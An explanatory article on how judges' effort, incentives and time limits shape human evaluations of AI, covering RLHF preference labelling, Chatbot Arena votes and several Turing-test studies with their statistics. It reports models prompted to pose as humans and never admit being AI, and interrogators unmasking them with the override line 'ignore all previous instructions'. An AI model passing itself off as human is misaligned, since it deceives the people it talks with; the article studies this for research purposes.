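# How judge attention and effort shape human evaluations of AI outputs

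## What human judgments of AI measure, and where effort enters

Human evaluation of AI is the practice of asking people to judge what an AI system has written, said or done. Researchers and companies use it where they have no automatic score they trust. They use the results to rank models publicly, train new ones and support claims that a machine can pass for a person. The people giving the verdicts, called judges, range from students in a laboratory to paid online workers and customers answering in a spare minute. Their verdicts depend on both the output and their effort, meaning the time, attention and active checking they put in, so a judge who skims a paragraph can reach the opposite conclusion from one who reads it closely.

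### Three kinds of judgment

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge called the interrogator chats by text with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party version, the interrogator chats with one of each and has to say which is the human. Researchers use such tests, and simpler ones in which people read a finished text, to find out how well machines imitate people and how easily a machine could deceive the public.

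When someone asks a chatbot for a birthday toast, gets two versions and picks one, they are judging which answer is better. Lambert's textbook on training models from preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes companies collecting such choices from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. The best-known public version is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard, and choices of the same form also serve as training data.

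An evaluator can check whether an AI's output is correct by comparing it with a source. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 online workers check 496 AI-written lines about hotels against the hotels' own descriptions. Companies use such checks to estimate how often a model errs and to decide whether its output is fit to publish.

A careless preference vote is much harder to catch than a careless factual check, because a preference, such as which toast is better, is largely a matter of taste. Whether a human wrote a text is a matter of fact, and whether a hotel overlooks a river mostly is too.

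### How preferences train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and each choice becomes a preference label. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer, so that the answers annotators chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. A formula links the gap in scores to the probability of each choice. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work for neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. The method is attractive because it needs so little human feedback, but this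 also means that the reward model can carry the annotators' habits, including carelessness, over to answers that no person sees. Leading developers still pay people for this work. Anthropic, in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. AI-generated preferences now supplement the human ones, though Lambert notes that the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

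### The conditions that can vary

The time a judge is allowed can differ from the time the judge spends. A five-minute limit can cut a careful interrogator short, while an annotator with no limit may still click after four seconds. A few seconds is enough for some tasks. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare clips that were one to two seconds long. That would be far too little time to judge two pages of legal advice.

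Employers use pay and bonuses to encourage attentive work, with mixed success. Schmidtová and colleagues paid workers £8 an hour, plus another £4.60 an hour if they passed two attention checks. Only 24% passed both, so the bonus did not guarantee attention, but without a comparison group on flat pay, we can't tell whether it helped.

"Expertise" can mean knowledge of the subject or practice in recognising AI output, and a judge may have one without the other. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Using AI does not automatically teach people to recognise its output. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants' previous time with AI made a negligible difference to their accuracy, but training with immediate feedback improved it. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.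 *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), however, found that such people detect AI text accurately, so the kind of use probably matters.

Fatigue can affect judgments within a single session. People who watch for rare events, as evaluators do when they look for occasional errors, tend to miss more of them as time goes on. Expectations formed before reading can also shift a judge's verdict. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between passages by GPT-4 and the French writer Raymond Queneau. They picked the AI's passage more often when it was falsely labeled as human-written than when it was labeled correctly.

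Judgments of the same models can also become harsher over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters may have raised their standards or started reading more closely, and the votes cannot be used to separate these explanations. Voters probably did not become less careful. Chen and colleagues point out that inattention would have pulled the stronger model's share of the decisive votes towards one half, but that share stayed flat in 2024.

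Their result also bears on the last condition, whether the judge sees two items side by side or one alone. Judging whether a single answer is good enough requires a standard that stays the same over time, which comparing two answers on the screen does not. On Chatbot Arena, that standard changed while the comparisons stayed stable.

### Guessing, and what it does to a result

The simplest model of low effort treats some verdicts as coin flips. Let *g* be the share of verdicts that are guesses and *a* the accuracy of judges who pay attention, in a task with two possible answers. Then

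observed accuracy = (1 − *g*) × *a* + *g*/2

because a guess is right half the time. Suppose attentive judges are right 90% of the time and 40% of verdicts are guesses. The observed accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 0.74. A reader of that result would conclude that the machine fools about one judge in four, when it fools only one in ten of those who are trying. The assumption has practical uses too: Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model a 10% chance that the person "responds uniformly at random".

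Low effort of this sort is random inattention, which pulls a result towards 50% but never past it, so long as attentive judges do at least as well as chance. It can still change a ranking, even though guesses help every model equally. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced a tenth of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. All three appeared in few of the comparisons, so their positions were more exposed to noise than a heavily sampled model's would be.

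Judges can also save effort by following a fixed rule instead of guessing at random, such as always calling the text with typos human. This rule is right every time if the human types sloppily and the machine spells perfectly, but wrong every time if the machine is instructed to add typos and the human types carefully. If the judges who flipped coins in the example above used this rule instead, observed accuracy would be 0.54 + 0.4 × *c*, where *c* is the share of pairs in which the typos are in the human's text. Accuracy would be 94% when *c* is 1, so the lazy judges would inflate the result, and 54% when *c* is 0. If half the judges followed the rule instead of 40%, the lowest possible accuracy would be 45%.

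This is directional error, in which judges who make little effort rely on a misleading cue that skews results one way. When interrogators in a Turing test pick the machine as the human in clearly more than half of the games, guessing alone cannot explain the result, so something drew them towards the machine.

In a 1952 BBC discussion quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), Turing allowed the machine tricks such as "making spelling mistakes". According to *Human or Not?* (2023), some players of an online guessing game assumed that only humans make typos, but the designers had told the bots to make some. Players recognised bots 60% of the time overall, but only 54.7% of the time in conversations where someone commented on spelling. The paper's explanation, that players took typos as proof of humanity, is a guess. Typos can still help judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*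 (2026), human participants made about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents, though the gap was less useful for spotting one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. How much typos help therefore depends on the model, and judges usually don't know which model they are facing.

Different groups of judges can also rely on different cues. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found that students in Vermont took neutral, unemotional prose as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors looked for enthusiasm and a promotional tone.

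Evaluators also take shortcuts when they choose between answers or check for errors. Lambert warns that annotators can favour longer answers and judge an answer by its opening words. In the hotel study, specialists reviewed a sample of the workers' error marks and found that slightly over half pointed to no error, which made the model look worse than it was. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as wrong when they could not quickly find it in a long description. An evaluator who skims and approves everything would instead undercount errors.

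### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy reflects both how well a judge can tell human from machine text and which answer the judge tends to give when unsure. A judge who labels every text machine-written, without reading any, will score 50% if half the texts are machine-written and 90% if nine in ten are.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, provides separate measures of how well a judge can tell machine from human and how much the judge leans towards one answer. The first, sensitivity, is written *d′* and pronounced "dee-prime". It is calculated from the hit rate (how often the judge says "machine" about a machine) and the false-alarm rate (how often the judge says "machine" about a human), and is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on the bell curve. A value of 0 means that the judge says "machine" equally often about both.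 The leaning towards one answer is called response bias.

A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2, and so does a more suspicious judge with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. On an even mix, the first judges 84% of items correctly and the second 74%, entirely because the second is more suspicious.

*d′* does not remove the effect of guessing. In the earlier example, a *d′* of about 2.6 among the attentive judges drops to about 1.3 once 40% of the verdicts are coin flips. A low value may therefore mean that the machine is hard to spot or that the judges paid little attention.

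### Why "no better than chance" is weak evidence

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons judges might score near 50% when telling machine output from human output. In a failure of encoding, the two kinds of output overlap so closely that no judge, however skilled, could tell them apart. In a failure of readout, the text contains a difference that the judge does not extract. A chance-level score is therefore not enough to show that machine and human output are indistinguishable, although it is naturally read that way.

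A more mundane explanation is small sample size. With 100 judgments, a standard statistical test needs 61 correct answers to rule out coin flipping, and judges whose true accuracy is 54% will get that many only about one time in ten. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared documents by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with documents by writers who had not. They picked the warned writer's document as the human one in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons, which is clearly above chance, but the same rate over 100 comparisons would not have been statistically distinguishable from chance.

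People can mistake a non-significant result for evidence that judges were guessing, and repeat the error for years when they cite it. At a 2017 conference, visitors to an exhibition floor tried to tell a human transcriber's mistakes from a speech recogniser's. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports that their success rate did not differ significantly from 50%, with a *p*-value of about 0.12, and calls the result preliminary. A *p*-value of 0.12 means that guessers would do at least that well about one time in eight, which is a poor basis for concluding that the visitors were guessing.

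Large samples reduce the effect of chance but not of carelessness. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. With that many participants, bad luck cannot explain much of the result. Guessing can explain only part of it. If attentive judges were right 90% of the time, about 97% of all verdicts would have to be random guesses to bring the average down to 51%. More plausibly, the attentive readers were also poor at the task or trusted misleading cues.

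An average can also hide good judges. If half the judges in a group are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 10% of the time, the group scores 50%. For this reason, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of AI teammates, calculates *d′* for each participant as well as for the whole sample.

### Control items

The usual remedy is a control item, a question that any attentive judge should get right. In a Turing test, it can be a conversation with ELIZA, a crude chatbot from the 1960s. In labelling work, it is often a golden question, a task with a known answer that the organisers mix in with the others. One check in the hotel study was a line describing views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, a mistake that two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, detected.

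Researchers can estimate *g* from control items. If attentive judges always get a two-option control item right, only guessers fail it, and half of them pass by luck. A failure rate of 20% then implies that 40% of the verdicts are guesses. Subtracting the correct guesses from the observed 74% and dividing by the share of attentive verdicts gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.6, which recovers the attentive judges' 90% accuracy. The calculation assumes that judges guess as often on the control items as on the rest, which fails if they recognise the control items.

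An annotator can also pass attention checks without judging well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, included about ten checks per 100 comments in the qualifying test and about three per 100 in the main round. Each check told the annotator which answers to select, so it tested only whether they were reading the comments. One annotator passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers dropped that annotator.

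Disagreement about preferences is hard to interpret because careful judges also disagree. For their work on Chatbot Arena, Zhao, Rush and Goyal recruited four computer science students who cared about the subject, gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time, and had them rate answers to open-ended questions. The students still agreed very little. A platform that threw out every voter who disagreed with the majority would lose careful people along with careless ones. The researchers suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models, on which honest judges tend to agree more, and asking voters to write down their reasons.

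## The San Diego Turing tests: students, paid workers, and five or fifteen minutes

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that interrogators in a three-party Turing test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (May 2026), kept those results and added a set of fifteen-minute games. Sceptics complained that students and online workers had not really tried to catch the machine. Much of that complaint can be tested, because Jones and Bergen varied both the judges and the time limit and used ELIZA, a crude 1960s chatbot, as a control.

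### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The workers got no bonus for judging correctly. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as a witness. A witness chats with the interrogator and tries to come across as the real human.

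Interrogators saw two chats on a split screen, one with the human witness and one with the machine, and sent the first message in each. The machine's replies arrived after a short delay that grew with the length of the messages. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their minds, interrogators chose the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They got no feedback between rounds. The final data covered 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four messages.

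Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and facts that the human players would know. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and these two models because they performed best in earlier trials of five prompts and seven models, so the 73% is the result for a hand-picked combination. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the basic prompt only.

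A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. If interrogators could not tell the two witnesses apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
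| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, which only matches keywords and rearranges what the user typed. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so on their own.

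### A pass with one group and a fail with the other

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 passed among Prolific workers, who judged it to be the human 42.1% of the time, not significantly below 50%. It failed among students, who did so 27.7% of the time, significantly below 50%. LLaMa with the basic prompt also passed among Prolific workers and failed among students. A team that tested only Prolific workers could have concluded that both models pass without a persona.

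The evidence for the Prolific pass is weak because it comes from only 76 games. The 95% confidence interval around 42.1% runs from roughly 31% to 53%, so the true rate could easily be one in three. The gap between the groups on this one witness could also be luck, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

All six machine witnesses did better against Prolific workers than against students. In total, the machine won 304 of 576 games on Prolific and 175 of 447 among students, so the workers correctly identified the human 47% of the time and the students 61%. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large, even allowing for each person judging several games. UC San Diego's release understates the difference when it describes the students as "slightly better".

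Changing the pass mark doesn't remove the problem. Turing predicted in 1950 that an average interrogator would one day have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Under an Effective Altruism Forum post about the preprint, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter wanted much stricter conditions for a pass, then conceded when another pointed out how modest Turing's terms were. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt still passes on those terms with the workers, who were right 58% of the time, but fails with the students, who were right 72% of the time. The workers caught ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 73% of its games, so it missed passing by three percentage points.

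Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they shared common ground with the human witnesses. An undergraduate can check whether a witness knows the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus, which isn't possible between two strangers on Prolific. This explanation is plausible, but the details of the games only partly support it. The models' prompts included the current psychology class schedule, which covered some of the obvious local questions. Students also did better than workers with all but one of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen identified, and the gap was among the largest for logic and maths problems, where knowing the campus doesn't help.

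The gap may also reflect differences between the human witnesses. Everyone played both roles, so changing the pool of judges also changed the people the machine was compared with. The students averaged 21 years old and the Prolific workers 39. A machine that types like a teenager may stand out less beside a student than beside a 39-year-old who writes in full sentences, and an interrogator who takes slang as a sign of humanity would then be wrong more often on Prolific. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from better judges and how much from more convincing humans. To separate the two, researchers would have to show each group the other's games.

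### What interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in only 12% did they ask about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had in mind. A game could count in more than one category.

Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify a language model, whose training text is full of small talk. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange, such as typing nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either. The strategies weren't assigned at random, so, as Jones and Bergen point out, the strategies themselves may have worked, or more perceptive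 interrogators may have been more likely to think of them.

The forum commenter who wanted stricter conditions described another trick he had used in a game on the public version of the test. He asked both witnesses, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" and then whether they were sure. The machine answered eight and didn't change its answer. The human correctly answered nine and sounded puzzled at being asked again. The trick took two questions, about half as many messages as the median interrogator sent, but this was one game against an unidentified model, and later models may count better.

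Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts also focused on manner. The largest group (27%) concerned linguistic style, such as "they had a typo", and another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Some interrogators reported only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the interrogator noticed how a witness handled questions, or that a witness did not know something any AI should know. Because models are trained on most of the internet, such ignorance is a useful sign that a witness is human, unless the model has been instructed to feign it.

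Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in either group, and age didn't either. In the same researchers' earlier public test, however, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models, and people who had played more games, were better at detecting AI. The results may differ because players of the public game chose to take part and could return as often as they liked, while students and paid workers played a set number of rounds. Self-reports are also a rough measure of expertise. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual accuracy.

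### Could they have been guessing?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticize the five-minute games in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. They note that people exchanged few messages, and that Jones and Bergen neither screened out confused participants with a quiz nor paid a bonus for correct verdicts. They suspect that switching between interrogator and witness confused people. They also object that accuracy fell as interrogators played more rounds, when practice should have improved it. In the journal version, the number of games completed had a significant effect among Prolific workers but not among students, so tiredness or boredom may have affected the workers. Only 76% of interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in the preprint, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that the setup was unsound.

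ELIZA's win rate of 23% also limits how many verdicts can have been guesses. Half of all guesses are wrong, so if attentive interrogators never took ELIZA for the human, 46% of the verdicts were guesses. This is a maximum, because any attentive interrogator who sincerely chose ELIZA gave it a win without guessing. Some interrogators did choose it sincerely, because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. Jones and Bergen quote people who picked ELIZA because "they were sarcastic" or "I don't think AI would be so rude".

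Random guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because it can't push a win rate past 50%. If 46% of verdicts really were guesses, the critics would be right that many interrogators weren't trying. But the more guessing they assume, the more often GPT-4.5 must have fooled everyone else. With half of those guesses in its favour, guessing would supply 23 of the 73 percentage points. The other 50 would have to come from the 54% of verdicts that were not guesses, which means attentive interrogators would have been fooled about 93% of the time (50/54).

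The 93% figure is correct only if interrogators guessed equally often against every system, and they may not have. An interrogator who has spotted ELIZA has no reason to guess, while one facing two equally believable strangers might pick at random. If interrogators guessed more often against GPT-4.5 than against ELIZA, the attentive ones must have been fooled more than 93% of the time. If they guessed less often, the figure falls towards 73% but cannot go below it. At most 54% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 can have been guesses, because with any more it could not have reached 73% even by winning every other game.

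Taking the groups separately tightens the limit. Among students, ELIZA's win rate of 18.3% allows at most 37% guesses. At that maximum, GPT-4.5 fooled about 80% of the attentive students. Among Prolific workers, ELIZA's 27.4% would allow 55% guesses, but GPT-4.5's 75.5% limits them to 49%. So unless the workers guessed less against GPT-4.5, or luck distorted ELIZA's 73 games with them, some attentive workers must have chosen ELIZA.

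In a related experiment reported in *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones explicitly used ELIZA as a check on inattention. Fifty people read transcripts of conversations with a single witness and decided whether that witness was human. They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, but judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes. Random clicking is unlikely to explain these results.

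Guessing matters more for results below 50%, where it makes a machine look better than it is. GPT-4.5's pass with the basic prompt is the clearest case. If 49% of the Prolific workers' verdicts were guesses, the attentive workers mistook it for the human only about 35% of the time. A critic could fairly say that inattention helped it pass.

Guessing also doesn't explain why the workers did worse than the students. Because guessing moves rates towards 50%, it could have raised the rates for the basic prompt from the high twenties into the forties, but it could not have raised the rate for LLaMa with the persona prompt from 45.4% to 64.7%. Some of what went wrong on Prolific made people more likely to choose the machine as the human.

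### Misled rather than random

The objection that interrogators made too little effort therefore works only if their errors favoured the machine, because they took an easy cue at face value. The effect of the persona prompt is strong evidence that something like this happened. Telling GPT-4.5 to act as a slangy introvert raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. Each interrogator talked to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona prompt, one of those two models with the basic prompt, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The persona and basic-prompt results therefore come from the same people, with the same pay and the same five minutes.

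A simple model shows what share of interrogators such a cue would have to mislead. Suppose that some interrogators always picked whichever witness sounded more like a young person online, that this was always GPT-4.5, and that the rest did exactly as well as interrogators had against the basic prompt. The first group would have to be about 58% of interrogators to produce a 73% win rate. That share is large but not implausible, given how many people made small talk and judged by style. Other explanations fit the data equally well. For example, nearly everyone may have paid close attention but relied on the same outdated idea of how a chatbot talks.

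The transcripts contained better clues than the ones the interrogators used. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of these conversations to machine judges in *Inverse Turing Bench*. The best judge identified the human 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the original interrogators.

A win rate of 73% is also an odd sort of pass, because indistinguishable witnesses would produce a rate of 50%. An interrogator who is wrong 73% of the time has detected a difference between the witnesses but mislabelled them. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, and that accuracy below 50% means the experimenters did something wrong. Their argument was about an earlier test with one witness at a time, where it doesn't work. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that interrogators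 judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time but judged real humans to be human more often, so the machine had not outperformed them. The argument is stronger against the three-party result.

Jones and Bergen concede that a machine picked as the human more often than real people are has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI, and that real people vary in how well they match. If both witnesses were human, one of them might also win most of the time. They add that the human witnesses might have kept up if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This seems to explain how a machine can score above 50%, but it also means that the score depends on what the public expects of chatbots, which can change quickly. A persona that works because people think AI is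 formal will stop working once they have met enough informal AI.

### Fifteen minutes

Evidence from the five-minute games is mixed on whether more time would help. Interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games, but less accurate against ELIZA. However, they could stop at any time, so the length of a game partly reflected how hard it was. Interrogators who spotted ELIZA at once could vote and move on, so the long ELIZA games would be left with those it had confused.

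For the replication, Jones and Bergen required every game to last the full fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who each played four rounds instead of eight, for a total of 396 games. The median conversation now had 22 messages. The machines were LLaMa with the persona prompt, ELIZA, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

Both language models passed again. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's rate was on the edge of statistical significance, and LLaMa's was not significantly different from chance.

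LLaMa and ELIZA also played the five-minute games on Prolific, and both did worse with more time. LLaMa fell from 64.7% to 55.6% and ELIZA from 27.4% to 16.8%. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, since each had about a one in ten chance of arising by luck, and the two sets of games used different people at different times. Still, both drops are in the direction one would expect if extra time helped judges.

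If the drops are real, the longer games may have reduced guessing, since ELIZA's new win rate allows for at most 34% guesses, down from 55% in the shorter Prolific games. But less guessing alone should have pushed LLaMa's win rate further above 50%, and it fell instead. The extra minutes would also have had to weaken whatever had been drawing interrogators towards LLaMa, perhaps because a persona is harder to keep up over 22 messages than over eight. Even so, interrogators did no better than chance against LLaMa.

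GPT-4.5 won 75.5% of its five-minute games on Prolific, and GPT-5 won 59.3% of its fifteen-minute games. Both the model and the time limit changed, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point difference came from the extra time. Jones and Bergen had also picked the persona prompt because it worked well with the earlier models. GPT-5 may have been worse at playing that character, and might have won as rarely in five minutes.

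The extra time did not necessarily bring more effort. Players exchanged about one message every 41 seconds in the long games, compared with one every 32 seconds in the short ones, and interrogators were no more accurate in games with more messages. Workers earn the same whether they spend the fifteen minutes asking harder questions or chatting about television. Jones and Bergen say they have not tested whether incentives would make people better at spotting the machine, and they also suggest trying expert judges and practice with feedback. Rahimov and colleagues had already built a test with a bonus for identifying the machine.

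## Turing tests with bonuses, screened judges or no time limit

Other researchers have given judges more incentive or more time to identify the machine than the San Diego interrogators had. Rahimov and colleagues screened their judges and paid a bonus for correct verdicts, while a group in New Zealand supervised every game and set no time limit. Judges in both experiments usually identified the machine. A Finnish test also had no time limit, but its judges did no better than chance.

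### A quiz, a bonus and a second chat window

Rahimov and colleagues ran two versions of the Turing test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the simple version, a worker chatted with one partner for two minutes, said whether it was a human or an AI, and received a flat $0.50. The partner was always an AI. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes and two chat windows, one with a human and one with an AI, and then said which was which. Players first had to pass a short quiz on their instructions, and software monitored them for inactivity. Base pay was again $0.50, and the judge and the human witness each earned another $0.50 if the judge was right.

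The machine in every game was Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The LLaMa model used in San Diego has 405 billion. Half of the experiments used a persona prompt with instructions to be sarcastic and quirky, make occasional typos and never admit to being an AI.

| Correct verdicts | Simple version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
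| No persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68.3%) | 27 of 29 (93.1%) |
| Persona prompt | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 22 of 31 (71.0%) |

Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points without the persona prompt and 27 with it. Rahimov and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether chance could explain these gaps. The test measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the version made no difference. They report a value of 4.97 without the persona prompt (*p* = 0.026) and 6.21 with it (*p* = 0.013). Recalculating from their counts gives 6.21 without the prompt (*p* = 0.013) and 5.24 with it (*p* = 0.022). Theported 6.21 therefore belongs to the comparison without the prompt, and 4.97 matches neither. Both gaps are still statistically significant after the correction.

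The enhanced version had more time, a second window, a quiz, an inactivity check and a bonus. Nobody played with only one of these changes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of the others. To measure it, researchers would have to offer the bonus to a random half of the judges and keep everything else the same. They would need about 390 games in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, and the groups here had between 29 and 41.

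The bonus was also less generous than it looks. The simple version took an average of 3 minutes 24 seconds, including a survey, so judges earned $8.82 an hour. The enhanced version took 8 minutes 58 seconds, so judges earned $6.69 an hour if they won the bonus and $3.35 if they missed it. Picking a window at random would win the bonus half the time, for an average of 25 cents. Judges who were right 71% of the time averaged about 35 cents, so careful judging earned them about 10 cents more than guessing. In fact-checking, too, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not raise raters' overall accuracy.

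Paying the human witness may have mattered as much as paying the judge. The bonus gave witnesses a reason to follow their instructions, which were to help the judge find the AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from witnesses working harder to sound human.

The quiz could have helped by removing people who would otherwise have guessed. If that were the only difference between the versions, about 58% of the judges in the simple version who faced the model without a persona prompt would have been guessing (0.58 × 50% + 0.42 × 93% ≈ 68%). That share is high but possible, given how many online workers failed the attention checks in the hotel study.

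The second window is probably the most important change, because it altered what "accuracy" meant. Every partner in the simple version was an AI, so response bias alone could have produced any score from zero to 100%. The 43.9% is a hit rate with no false-alarm rate to compare it with. Judges with two windows have to call one partner human and the other an AI, so a general tendency to trust or suspect partners doesn't affect their accuracy.

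Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how much the format matters. Being right 71% of the time with two windows corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.8. Judges with that sensitivity would have scored 43.9% in the simple version if they also mistook about 17% of real humans for AI. That rate is quite plausible, since judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken conversations, failed to recognise about 13% of the English-speaking humans as human. The whole gain against the persona prompt could therefore have come from the format rather than from more careful judging. Without the persona prompt, the format would explain the whole gain only if judges had mistaken about 5% of humans for AI. That seems low, so some of that gain probably reflects better judging.

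Conversation length also suggests that judges in the enhanced version made more effort. Their conversations averaged 14 messages, compared with a median of 8 in San Diego's five-minute games. But the extra messages did not necessarily contain harder questions. The most common topic against the persona prompt was the weather, which came up in 11 of the 31 games and was among the least useful topics in San Diego. Judges who discussed it were right 73% of the time, close to the average. In conversations about five less common topics, including humour, logic and requests for personal details, judges were right 83% of the time, but that was only five out of six conversations.

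The result also doesn't show that a bonus would have helped the San Diego interrogators detect GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, the small Llama model won 29% of its games, which is between the San Diego rates for ELIZA and for GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt. The judges in the enhanced test therefore caught one weak imitator about as often as ordinary interrogators caught others. If one more of the 31 judges had been wrong, accuracy would have been 68%, and Llama would have passed by Turing's 70% mark.

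### Supervised games with no time limit

Turing introduced his test with a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman and an interrogator, communicating only in writing, has to tell him apart from a real woman. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most modern experiments skip the first game and compare the machine's results with chance. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They interpret Turing's test as one the machine passes if interrogators are no better at identifying it than at identifying the man.

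Temtsin and colleagues also took unusual care to keep participants attentive. Each person played a single game in a single role. The interrogator sat in one room with a laptop for each conversation, and the contestants sat in another. Everyone answered a question to confirm that they understood their role, and practised with a dummy chatbot, while the experimenter watched by video from outside. Interrogators could take as long as they liked before sticking a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. Because Turing had said that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, the researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer game. They discarded two games because of server trouble and eight because players misunderstood their roles, which left 37 games of each type.

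Interrogators identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99.9%, so the model failed by a wide margin. In the man-imitates-woman game, interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not significantly different from chance. (One sentence in the paper attaches the two scores to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical tables make it clear which is which.)

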